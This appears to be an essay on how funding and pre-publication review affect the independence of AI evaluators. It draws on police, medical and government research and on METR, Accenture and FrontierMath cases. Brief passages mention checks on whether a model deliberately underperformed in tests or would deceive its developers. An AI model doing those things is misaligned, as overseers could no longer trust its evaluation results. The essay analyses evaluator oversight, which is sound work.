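| Direct fee | The next contract | Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models |
| Grant or donation | The next grant | Foundations support METR |
| Salary | A job | The Boston police paid half of Braga's salary |
| Free computing | The means to run large tests | OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Equity | Part of the value of the shares | An evaluator still holds shares from an earlier job at an AI company |

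If an evaluator owns shares in the company, a damaging report can reduce the value of those shares without the company punishing anyone. This is a practical problem because evaluators recruit from AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

### Research posts paid for by the police

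The four Danish researchers disclosed their funding at the top of their article. The Danish National Police paid for all of Hartmann's PhD. It also funded and employed Høgh as a special adviser while she worked on a PhD in anthropology at Copenhagen University. Hestehave held a PhD fellowship at Aalborg University while working as a senior adviser at the police's national investigation centre. Rønn had previously worked for the police as a strategic analyst.

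A salary like this puts less pressure on any single finding than a fee for one report does, because the researcher gets paid whatever this month's interviews show. It can also support work that no police chief would have commissioned. But a doctoral student who gets both her income and her data from the same organisation could lose her degree as well as her job if they fall out. Readers can't tell from the disclosures whether this affected anyone's conclusions, but they can take the arrangement into account.

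### Who found Tasers safe

Researchers can test whether funding is associated with different conclusions by comparing many studies of the same question. Tasers, the stun guns that many police officers carry, are a good subject because the manufacturer, then called TASER International, paid for much of the safety research. In *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research*, Azadani, Tseng and colleagues (2011) collected 50 studies on humans and animals. They counted a study as tied to the company if the company had funded it or an author had disclosed a financial relationship. Two reviewers who did not know the purpose then sorted the studies' conclusions.

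| Conclusion about Tasers | Studies with ties | Studies without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Not harmful | 16 | 7 |
| Unlikely to be harmful | 6 | 8 |
| Probably harmful | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 27 |

Of the 23 tied studies, 22 (96%) fell into the two safe categories, compared with 15 of the 27 others (56%). A tied study was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to find Tasers safe. Azadani and colleagues conclude that tied studies were nearly 18 times more likely to do so, but they misread an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The odds of a safe verdict were 22 to 1 with ties and 15 to 12 without, which gives an odds ratio of 17.6.

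The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 150.1, because it depends heavily on the one tied study that found probable harm. If one more tied study had found probable harm, the ratio would have dropped to 8.4.

The gap is still large, and bias by company-funded researchers is only one possible cause. The two groups often ran different experiments. Some company-funded studies used healthy volunteers shocked in the back, far from the heart, while some critical ones used anaesthetised pigs shocked close to the heart. Pigs' hearts are also more prone to dangerous rhythms than human hearts. Each team could therefore have reported its experiment accurately. The company may also have been slower to publish bad results, or chosen to fund researchers who already thought the weapons safe.

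Researchers who take no company money can also have conflicts of interest. Azadani and colleagues suspected that some critics of Tasers were earning money as expert witnesses in lawsuits against the manufacturer, but could not establish which. A member of their team, Byron Lee, had led a study in the sample that linked the introduction of Tasers to more sudden deaths in custody. Leaving that study out would barely change the result, but Lee was helping to judge a debate in which he had taken a side.

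A tie to the company also doesn't make a conclusion false. Bozeman, Hauda and colleagues (2009) had US government support for *Safety and injury profile of conducted electrical weapons* and called their study independent. They found that more than 99% of people police had shocked suffered no significant injury.

Comparisons in medicine are much larger. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about 1.3 times as often as other studies. The Taser result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, though the medical comparisons are also correlations.

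### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to showing what money does. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change that arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

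- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew the auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to accept.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a pool of money that the researchers had raised. Other factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
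- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system and found that auditors were making up results. For one common air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

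The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more willing to report violations at the factories where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories also polluted less once their auditors became more truthful. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share that met the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the measured drop comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the full figure because those factories had long records of violations.

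The experiment can't show which part of the package caused the improvement, because every factory in the new system got all of it. Testing each part separately would have taken many more factories, and some parts would probably fail alone. A factory that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid. An auditor with a higher fee but no back-checks could keep the extra money and still invent readings. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

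AI companies and their evaluators should not expect an 80% improvement from copying the scheme. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. In AI, the more plausible danger is that honest evaluators become biased without noticing, and rewards for accuracy may do less to correct that. An engineer can also measure a chimney again, but if two teams disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developers, they have no agreed measurement to settle it. Back-checks would work better for tests that a second team can repeat, such as whether a model can complete a given hacking task.

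The effect on pollution may carry over even less well to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, so a truthful audit was expensive for a heavy polluter. An embedded evaluator's report is not backed by such penalties.

### How METR and Transluce pay their way

The best-known AI evaluators avoid the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several large foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. With that much outside money, METR could lose a company's goodwill without endangering its finances.

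METR accepts "significant free tokens" from companies. AI companies charge users by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens amount to free use of the models. When METR uses them to test the company's own model, the gift is fairly harmless, because otherwise METR would be paying the company it was judging. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them more like a grant. METR could help readers judge how much this matters by publishing what the tokens would have cost and which companies gave them.

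Donors can have interests too. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but investors can also profit from those companies, and METR's supporters include individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. Other donors may create the opposite pressure, because people who give money out of fear of an AI catastrophe might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding little risk. Any such pressure has not stopped METR from repeatedly agreeing with Anthropic that the risk from the company's current models is low.

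Transluce takes no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce cannot take any of this away and sell it, so the support gives it little reason to flatter OpenAI. However, OpenAI could limit what Transluce finds by limiting how much computing it gets. A rare failure may show up only after thousands of attempts, and an evaluator who can run only a few hundred will probably miss it. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a minimum amount of computing before the work starts.

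### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has chosen a more conventional arrangement with Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. These sums are expectations and cover more than fees, so they do not show how much Anthropic will pay for any one assessment.

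Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although the company says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic explains that neither source exists yet. That is mostly fair, though the British government's support for METR shows that some public money is available.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem than the direct fee. The two companies sell AI services together, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude would hurt Accenture's own sales. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the companies had formed a joint business group, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Claude. According to Anthropic, they also agreed to invest together in a centre inside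 Accenture that designs new products built on Claude.

Financial auditors are not allowed to have ties like these. In 2004 a judge at the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months. The firm had audited the software company PeopleSoft while the two were in business together, partly through Ernst & Young's work installing PeopleSoft products for other customers. Accenture's position is very similar. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally.

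Accenture's size offers some protection, because it earns tens of billions of dollars a year and could easily survive without Anthropic's fees. A small nonprofit that lost a contract this large might have to close. But size did not protect Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the partners who handled the Enron account. The people who manage the Anthropic account at Accenture will also have far more at stake than the firm as a whole.

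Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping those people away from the evaluation and by paying Faculty's evaluators without regard to sales of Claude services. Readers would still have good reason to give a critical report from Accenture more weight than a favourable one.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI's funding of a mathematics test shows why the terms attached to the money matter. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing AI models' mathematical ability. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the test.

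OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had most of the solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train its models on them. Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but had not finished it when OpenAI announced the score. Some mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

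No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke its promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but this was a different version of the model with less computing time, and Epoch had updated the problem set. The gap therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Still, outsiders had to take the promise on trust, and for six weeks they did not know it had been made.

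Epoch could have avoided most of this and still had OpenAI fund the same test, under a grant that let Epoch own the problems, kept the solutions from OpenAI and allowed immediate disclosure. Hartmann and colleagues had closer financial ties to their host than Epoch had to OpenAI, but they disclosed those ties on the first page.

### Who would control a pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in 2025. An assessor could work with the same company only for a limited period.

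The fund would remove the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, because a company could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. It could also support newcomers without wealthy donors. Companies can probably afford much larger contributions than Koivula and Tlaie proposed. Anthropic's expected investment with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of their proposed range.

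Control of the money is harder to settle. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the companies under assessment would help set up the body that hires their assessors. Each might welcome a tough report on a rival, but they share an interest in avoiding expensive tests and any finding that the whole industry is moving too fast. A fund they controlled together could reliably pay for tough assessments of individual companies and still avoid the questions that threaten all of them.

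The companies could also influence the fund through its entry requirements. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a track record of testing AI models for weaknesses. But an organisation can build a record of testing unreleased models only if companies have given it access. The fund should also accept experience from other fields or with openly available models, so that organisations that were refused access can still qualify.

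Money for the fund should be hard to withdraw. If contributions are voluntary and yearly, the companies can respond to unwelcome reports by paying less, and the fund's staff will know this. US law deals with the same problem in accounting by requiring public companies to pay a fee to the board that oversees their auditors. Until a government does something similar for AI, companies could commit several years' money in advance. Most of the fund's board members should have no financial ties to the industry.

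Gujarat's experience also suggests that limiting how long an assessor stays with one company would achieve little by itself. The old system there barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, required auditors to renew their certificates and threatened to strike off those who cheated, but it lacked regular back-checks, and auditors still made up results. A pooled fund could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of each assessor's tests, provided the company gave that team access too.

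METR might be better off without money from such a fund. Its donors already let it work without company fees, and money pooled from AI companies would make it more dependent on the industry. The fund would do more good for evaluations like Accenture's, which the company being evaluated would otherwise pay for directly.

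## What publication review does to police, government and medical research

Evaluators who fund their own work may still need the host's agreement before they publish. Publication review is the host's or funder's right to read a report before release and to ask for or require changes. It can range from correcting a date to blocking the report.

### Fact-checking, redaction, delay and veto

Suppose researchers inside a police force examine 1,000 searches of members of the public and find no legal grounds on file for 300 of them. After reading the draft, the force could respond in four ways.

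| Power | What the force does | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Shows that officers had filed the grounds for 40 of the searches elsewhere | A corrected figure of 26% instead of 30% |
| Redaction | Removes the names of the police stations | How common the problem is, but not where |
| Delay | Holds the report until the city has renewed the chief's contract | Everything, but too late to affect that decision |
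| Veto | Stops the report | Nothing, perhaps not even that the study took place |

Researchers who refuse to let a police force fact-check their draft will publish avoidable mistakes, but the force has little reason to point out mistakes in its own favour. Suppose a draft reports that 300 of 1,000 searches, or 30%, had no legal grounds. The researchers wrongly failed 40 searches and wrongly passed another 40, so the mistakes cancel out and 30% is right. If the force corrects only the mistakes that hurt it, the report gives 26%, which is wrong even though every correction was accurate. Researchers can guard against this by rechecking some of the favourable cases whenever the force challenges unfavourable ones.

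The four powers also overlap. A host with no deadline for checking facts can use the check to delay a report, and a redaction that removes the main finding has much the same effect as a veto.

### A critical study that the police paid for

In 1980 the head of London's Metropolitan Police, Sir David McNee, asked the Policy Studies Institute, an independent research body, for a "warts and all" portrait of his force. *Police and People in London* (Smith and Gray, 1985) describes how the institute surveyed 2,420 Londoners and 1,770 officers, and spent two years observing police work and reading internal documents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are 'bobbies' as friendly, honest as Londoners thought?* reports that the researchers found that racial prejudice was pervasive and that officers often lied to protect colleagues accused of misconduct. They also found that most Londoners had a fairly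 good opinion of the police.

The police had paid £128,328 for the research, about four-fifths of its cost, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. A charity gave the other £30,000, and the institute paid for publication. In October 1982, a year before the report was ready, a minister told Parliament that publication was a matter for the institute "in consultation with" the commissioner (Hansard, 1982). The force could therefore comment on the report, but the institute decided whether to release it, and published it in November 1983.

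By then McNee had left. His successor, Sir Kenneth Newman, broadly accepted the findings and ordered changes to management training, but admitted he would not have commissioned the study. The institute's right to publish had protected this report but could not ensure that the next commissioner would ask for another.

Newman had written his own report on policing London at the home secretary's request. The government declined to publish it in full because, according to Hansard (1983), ministers had never published reports they had requested from chief officers. There is a stronger case for keeping a chief's advice to a minister secret than for withholding a survey of the public. Still, Londoners could read all of one report about their police that year but only part of the other, and the one they could read in full may well have been the more critical.

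The institute's study is only one case, though, and a famous one because the report came out.

### Burglary projects and youth courts

Researchers who worked for the British government two decades later describe much worse treatment. Hope and Walters give two detailed accounts in *Critical thinking about the uses of research*.

Tim Hope, a criminologist at Keele University, led one of three teams that the Home Office hired to evaluate local projects against burglary. His team received about £1.2 million. Besides its main report, it wrote three others for the Home Office, which handled them in two different ways:

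- It declined to publish one, on research methods, saying that policymakers and practitioners would not be interested and that its publishing budget had shrunk. It let the team publish the report elsewhere.
- It said it would summarise the other two in its own publications, and then nothing appeared. The team's contract gave the Home Office first option to publish, and officials never formally released the researchers from it.

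The second outcome was worse for readers, even though the Home Office had openly refused only the first report. A right of first refusal without a deadline works as a veto that nobody has to take responsibility for using.

In June 2003 the Home Office published its own early findings from all three teams' data. Its press release announced that "groundbreaking projects" had cracked burglary, and a minister spoke of a "tremendous impact". Hope had seen a draft and told officials that the method was unreliable. He repeated this criticism in a 2004 journal article, after sending the Home Office a copy. Officials did not object, and suggested an improvement to one of his tables. Hope was free to publish his criticism, but it appeared after the minister had promoted the findings to the public.

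Officials could also shape what readers learned by deciding how much detail to publish. When the MP Martin Linton asked for the results from the London borough of Wandsworth, a minister replied that a report on how the projects had run was late and would not identify them individually (Hansard (2004)). An average across many projects can hide that some had no effect.

In emails that Hope obtained, Home Office officials wrote that they had received more than 80 reports from the wider crime programme, that many used weak methods, and that they had worked hard to make the findings usable. They also thought Hope's statistical method was weaker than the alternative. They may have been right about some of this, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the unpublished reports. Weak methods are a good reason for a department to keep its name off a report, but not to stop the researchers from publishing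 it under their own names, where other specialists could judge it.

The second account comes from Reece Walters, who had already criticised official control of criminology in his 2003 book *Deviant Knowledge*. He was on a team that evaluated two pilot youth courts for Scotland's devolved government, then called the Scottish Executive. The team delivered a draft in October 2005 and, after months of questions from officials, a final version in April 2006. The Executive did not publish it until November.

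Walters and a colleague had written a critical article for an academic journal. When a newspaper reported on it in May, the Executive said the researchers had broken their contract. It ended the contract and withheld £15,138. An official also warned their university that the Executive would take the episode into account when assessing the university's future bids. The university opened a disciplinary investigation into both researchers and found no case to answer.

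It is unclear whether they had broken the contract. The project's leader thought a separate academic article was allowed, and said the Executive had merged two contracts into one without her realising. But the threat of losing future work was real whatever the contract meant. The university faced it too, and had many other projects to consider and less reason than Walters to defend this one.

Hope and Walters both describe quarrels they took part in, and Walters writes as a campaigner. He concluded that academics should boycott government-commissioned research until they could publish it without interference. A general boycott would also do the public some harm, because researchers who refuse every official commission give up the access that made the Policy Studies Institute's report possible. Researchers could instead refuse contracts that let the government block publication.

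### How delay changes a debate

In 2015 the charity Sense about Science asked Sir Stephen Sedley, a former Court of Appeal judge, to investigate claims that the British government was withholding research it had paid for. In *Missing Evidence*, Sedley (2016) found good evidence that departments had delayed publication, sometimes for political reasons, but no recent evidence that they had suppressed research indefinitely.

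In one of his cases, the government asked researchers at Sheffield University to compare a minimum price for alcohol with a ban on selling it below cost. They estimated that after ten years a minimum price of 45p a unit would prevent about 625 deaths a year, and the ban about 15. In July 2013 the government rejected the minimum price and chose the ban. The researchers released their figures the same day, so nobody outside government could use them to argue against the decision beforehand.

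Ministers had not silenced the Sheffield researchers, who had agreed at the outset to publish alongside the government's response, partly so that the government would have their latest evidence. Their case shows that an agreement about timing can stop researchers from publishing when their work would be most useful, even if nothing is cut from the report.

Delay can also leave a false claim unanswered. According to the researchers who wrote a study of food banks, the environment department held it back for eight months in 2013. Meanwhile, a welfare minister argued that more people were using food banks because there were more of them. The study pointed instead to sudden financial crises, often linked to changes in benefits. The department blamed its review process for the delay, but the researchers said that the first reviews had been positive and that officials later raised worries about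 policy.

A department's refusal to publish matters less if the authors can publish elsewhere. In 2007 the Home Office declined to release a Bristol University report that argued against raising the minimum age for marriage visas from 18 to 21. The home secretary cited faults in the first draft, including biased sampling. The researchers published it themselves that August, which gave Parliament and the public a chance to judge the evidence while the government was still consulting. The government raised the age anyway, and in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change for lack of robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages.

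Sedley could not work out how common such delays were, because many departments did not know what research they had commissioned. Only four of the 24 he asked gave him a full list, and ten said that compiling one would cost too much. He used the term "ghost research" for studies that get lost when the officials who ordered them change jobs. Rutter, in *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, saw his findings as evidence more of carelessness than of deliberate suppression. That seems fair for most of the missing studies, and Sedley thought that departments probably published most research without undue delay. But poor records also make deliberate suppression easier to hide, because people don't notice that a report is missing if it was never listed.

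The government took comfort from Sedley's findings. In Hansard's *Government-commissioned Research Debate* (2017), Lord Young told the House of Lords that Sedley had identified a problem of delay, not suppression. But in the paragraph Lord Young quoted, Sedley went on to say that delay can do as much damage as indefinite suppression. The alcohol study supports Sedley's point. A delay of a few months matters little if a finding will stay relevant for decades, but it can make a finding too late to inform a decision due next week. AI evaluations are often this time-sensitive because a company may replace the model within months.

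### How often drug companies can control publication

Nobody seems to have collected a large number of police research contracts, so there are no good figures on how many give the force a veto. Medicine has better records, because researchers must send the plan for a drug trial, called a protocol, to an ethics committee before they begin.

*Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them (50%), the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 (41%) contained other constraints. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. The paper found similar constraints in 44 protocols from 2004.

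A company could also delay a paper without forbidding it. Under the older protocols, it could demand new analyses when its results differed from the researchers', say it could not afford the extra work, or insist on waiting for a patent. The journalist Jonathan Gornall reported that Denmark's drug industry association publicly attacked the study and formally accused the researchers of misconduct.

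A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), later found much the same pattern elsewhere. It examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and 393 of those (86%) gave the company a right to reject manuscripts or at least to review them.

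That 86% combines vetoes with rights of review, so it doesn't show how many trials had a veto. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count the two separately but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. If trained researchers could not tell from the document whether a company could block a paper, the scientists who signed it may not have known either.

Readers of the articles knew even less. Researchers had published 240 of the trials with restrictive agreements:

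| What the article told readers | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the agreement | 177 | 74% |
| That the company could review or reject the manuscript | 45 | 19% |
| That there were no constraints | 18 | 8% |

Neither team measured how often companies used these powers, or whether the results changed. The figures from Kasenda and colleagues allow a rough check on whether trials went unpublished. Researchers published 61% of the trials with restrictive agreements and 72% of those without constraints. Only 39 trials had no constraints, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company could also influence an article without blocking it, and two-thirds of the published articles had at least one company employee as an author.

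These protocols are more than 20 years old, and journals have since tightened their disclosure rules. Editors can also refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, where no editor will ask about the contract.

### What readers can infer from silence

A veto can mislead readers even if everything they read is true. Suppose evaluators test 100 AI systems, of which 20 are unsafe. They find a problem in 80% of the unsafe systems and wrongly report one in 10% of the safe ones. They publish only when they report a problem.

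That makes 24 adverse reports, 16 about unsafe systems and eight about safe ones. The other 76 systems get no report, and four of these are unsafe. If evaluators can publish freely, a reader who sees no adverse report about a system can put the chance that it is unsafe at four in 76, or about 5%, down from 20% before the test.

If companies silently block half of the adverse reports, eight about unsafe systems and four about safe ones, those 12 systems look the same to readers as the 76 that never had an adverse report. Of these 88 systems, 12 are unsafe, or about 14%.

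| What readers see | Free publication | Half blocked in silence | Half blocked, with each block disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adverse report | 24 systems, 67% unsafe | 12 systems, 67% unsafe | 12 systems, 67% unsafe |
| Notice of a blocked report | None | None | 12 systems, 67% unsafe |
| Neither | 76 systems, 5% unsafe | 88 systems, 14% unsafe | 76 systems, 5% unsafe |

Readers who don't know about the blocking will still think the risk is 5%, when it is more than twice that. Readers who do know will suspect all 88 systems, including 72 safe ones that no evaluator complained about. Companies with safe systems therefore have a reason to want blocks disclosed.

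If companies must disclose every report they block, the risk for a system with neither a published report nor a disclosed block falls back to about 5%. Readers then know which systems to worry about, but they still don't know what the blocked reports said, so disclosure wouldn't help someone who needs to fix the problem.

In practice, companies would probably block the most damaging reports rather than a random half, which would make silence even less reassuring. If they blocked every adverse report, readers would learn nothing from silence and the risk would stay at 20%.

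The example also depends on evaluators saying nothing when they find no problem. If they always published their results, good or bad, and readers had a list of every evaluation under way, a missing report would reveal the block. This is one reason to keep the kind of public register that Sedley recommended for government research, since it would expose many vetoes even if no one admitted to them.

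### Giving police chiefs a say over negative results

Some advice on working with the police, however, favours giving them a say in publication. Erin Kerrison and co-authors wrote a paper on the National Justice Database, which collects American data on contact between the police and the public. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, they recommend encouraging police chiefs to take part by letting them give input on publishing negative results. The foreword to Iwama and Hill (2026), in *Enhancing Police Research Partnerships*, calls on police and researchers to work as equal partners throughout the research, which, taken literally, would include the decision to publish.

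Kerrison and her co-authors have practical reasons. Many officers fear researchers, and a chief who expects hostile headlines can refuse to take part. The economist Jonathan Portes told Sedley's inquiry that government faces an "insuperable dilemma", because the more the rules stop ministers from delaying or rewriting research, the less reason ministers have to commission it. Newman's remark about the Policy Studies Institute gives his argument some support.

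Sedley answered that the departments with research registers were among those that did the most research. This is mildly encouraging but not conclusive, since departments that value research may be more likely to keep a register.

The advice is risky because "input" could mean anything from correcting a number to stopping a report. If a force joins a study and then blocks the bad results, the public learns no more than if the force had refused to take part. The public may even be worse off, because a long list of participating forces makes the published results look complete. The force might still learn something, but researchers should then call the work private advice.

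Chiefs could have a good deal of influence without a veto. Researchers could show them the draft, correct errors, give them a few weeks to respond and print their objections next to the findings. Sedley thought the Home Office should have published the Bristol report alongside its own critique. Advance notice would help a chief who mainly fears being surprised by the press, but one who fears the finding itself may still refuse to cooperate. Researchers would do better to record that refusal than to offer a veto in exchange for cooperation.

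## What AI companies have cut from evaluators' reports

AI companies also review evaluators' reports before publication. METR's publications show how they use this power, because METR usually tells readers what the company was allowed to change. In the 15 months to November 2026, the cuts grew from a few details to most of the evidence behind a major finding.

| METR report | What the company could do | What readers did not get | Effect on conclusions, according to METR |
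|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed it before release | Checklist details, some of the model's reasoning, background on an interim report | None |
| Review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each company could withdraw, or remove non-public information about itself | Some details that supported METR's main claims | METR noted only the cuts it considered highly relevant |
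| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | Confidential details | None |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR could still share its main conclusions |

The record contains only published reports, so it can't show whether a company has ever blocked a report. Readers also have to take METR's word that a cut did not matter.

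### Small cuts in 2025

Lucas Sato of METR wrote on the forum LessWrong that the public report on GPT-5 left out details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that OpenAI's review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as formal oversight.

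METR uses the checklist to ask a company to confirm facts that outsiders can't establish by testing a model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report two months later, it used a similar list and published the questions. METR asked, for example, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests, and whether Anthropic had trained it in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous ability. METR expected its assessment to depend on the answers, which it could not publish.

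Anthropic then read METR's review and changed nothing, but METR had already left out the answers because it knew they were confidential. A report that a company leaves unchanged can therefore still lack evidence that readers need.

In the same project, METR also checked what Anthropic had cut from its own risk report. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the public versions and asked it to comment publicly on the differences. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced those reasons fairly against the public interest, and whether any cut mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

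Anthropic's cuts were fairly small. They covered how it filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed, and how far some internal research had progressed. METR found the cuts justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about the differences in ability between certain models. The final version included more about these differences but not the figures, which METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold.

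This kind of check is valuable because readers learn from someone outside the company whether it left out anything inconvenient. METR (2026) did this check again in March 2026 for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

But the check covers only text that the company wrote and then removed, not evidence it never put in the draft. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no redactions that it wanted METR to comment on. In an updated review, METR pointed out that the report nevertheless relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

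### Broader powers in 2026

The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had more control than Anthropic had used in 2025. Each could withdraw partway through for any reason, and could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a cut only if it considered the cut highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that a number of interesting details supporting its key claims were cut without a note.

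METR had some reason not to flag every missing detail, since doing so would have made the report tiresome to read. But readers can't tell whether a passage lacks detail because METR had little evidence or because something was cut. The missing details supported METR's claims, so the public report probably made its case look weaker than it was. METR could have avoided much of the confusion by publishing the number of cuts for each company, or for all four together if separate figures would have identified someone.

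METR handled the final draft better, sending the companies a copy one week before publication as a courtesy, not for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This let the companies correct mistakes without reopening negotiations.

OpenAI had more control over publication in June, when its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said in a footnote that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

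That right covered the most important part of the post, because METR's reassuring conclusion about automated AI research relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately. If the scores had supported an alarming conclusion, OpenAI could have stopped METR from telling the public. A company can easily keep to an informal understanding when it likes the conclusion, so the June post is little evidence of how OpenAI would treat one it disliked.

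Anthropic had a different power over METR's short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It could review and edit METR's first draft before METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a new model. Editing can be harder to detect than redaction, because a reader may notice a black bar but not a softened adjective. METR's approval means that it was willing to stand by the final text, but it might have chosen different words on its own.

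### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

The largest known cuts were to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the assessment, with Anthropic's redactions, on 5 November.

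METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Together, these two estimates leave a wide range for AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is adding 0.8 times the old pace. If the pace has instead risen to 1.3 times the old one, AI is adding only about a quarter of the old pace, and if it has tripled, 1.6 times. The 80% is itself a rough guess, so readers have good reason to want the evidence behind both numbers.

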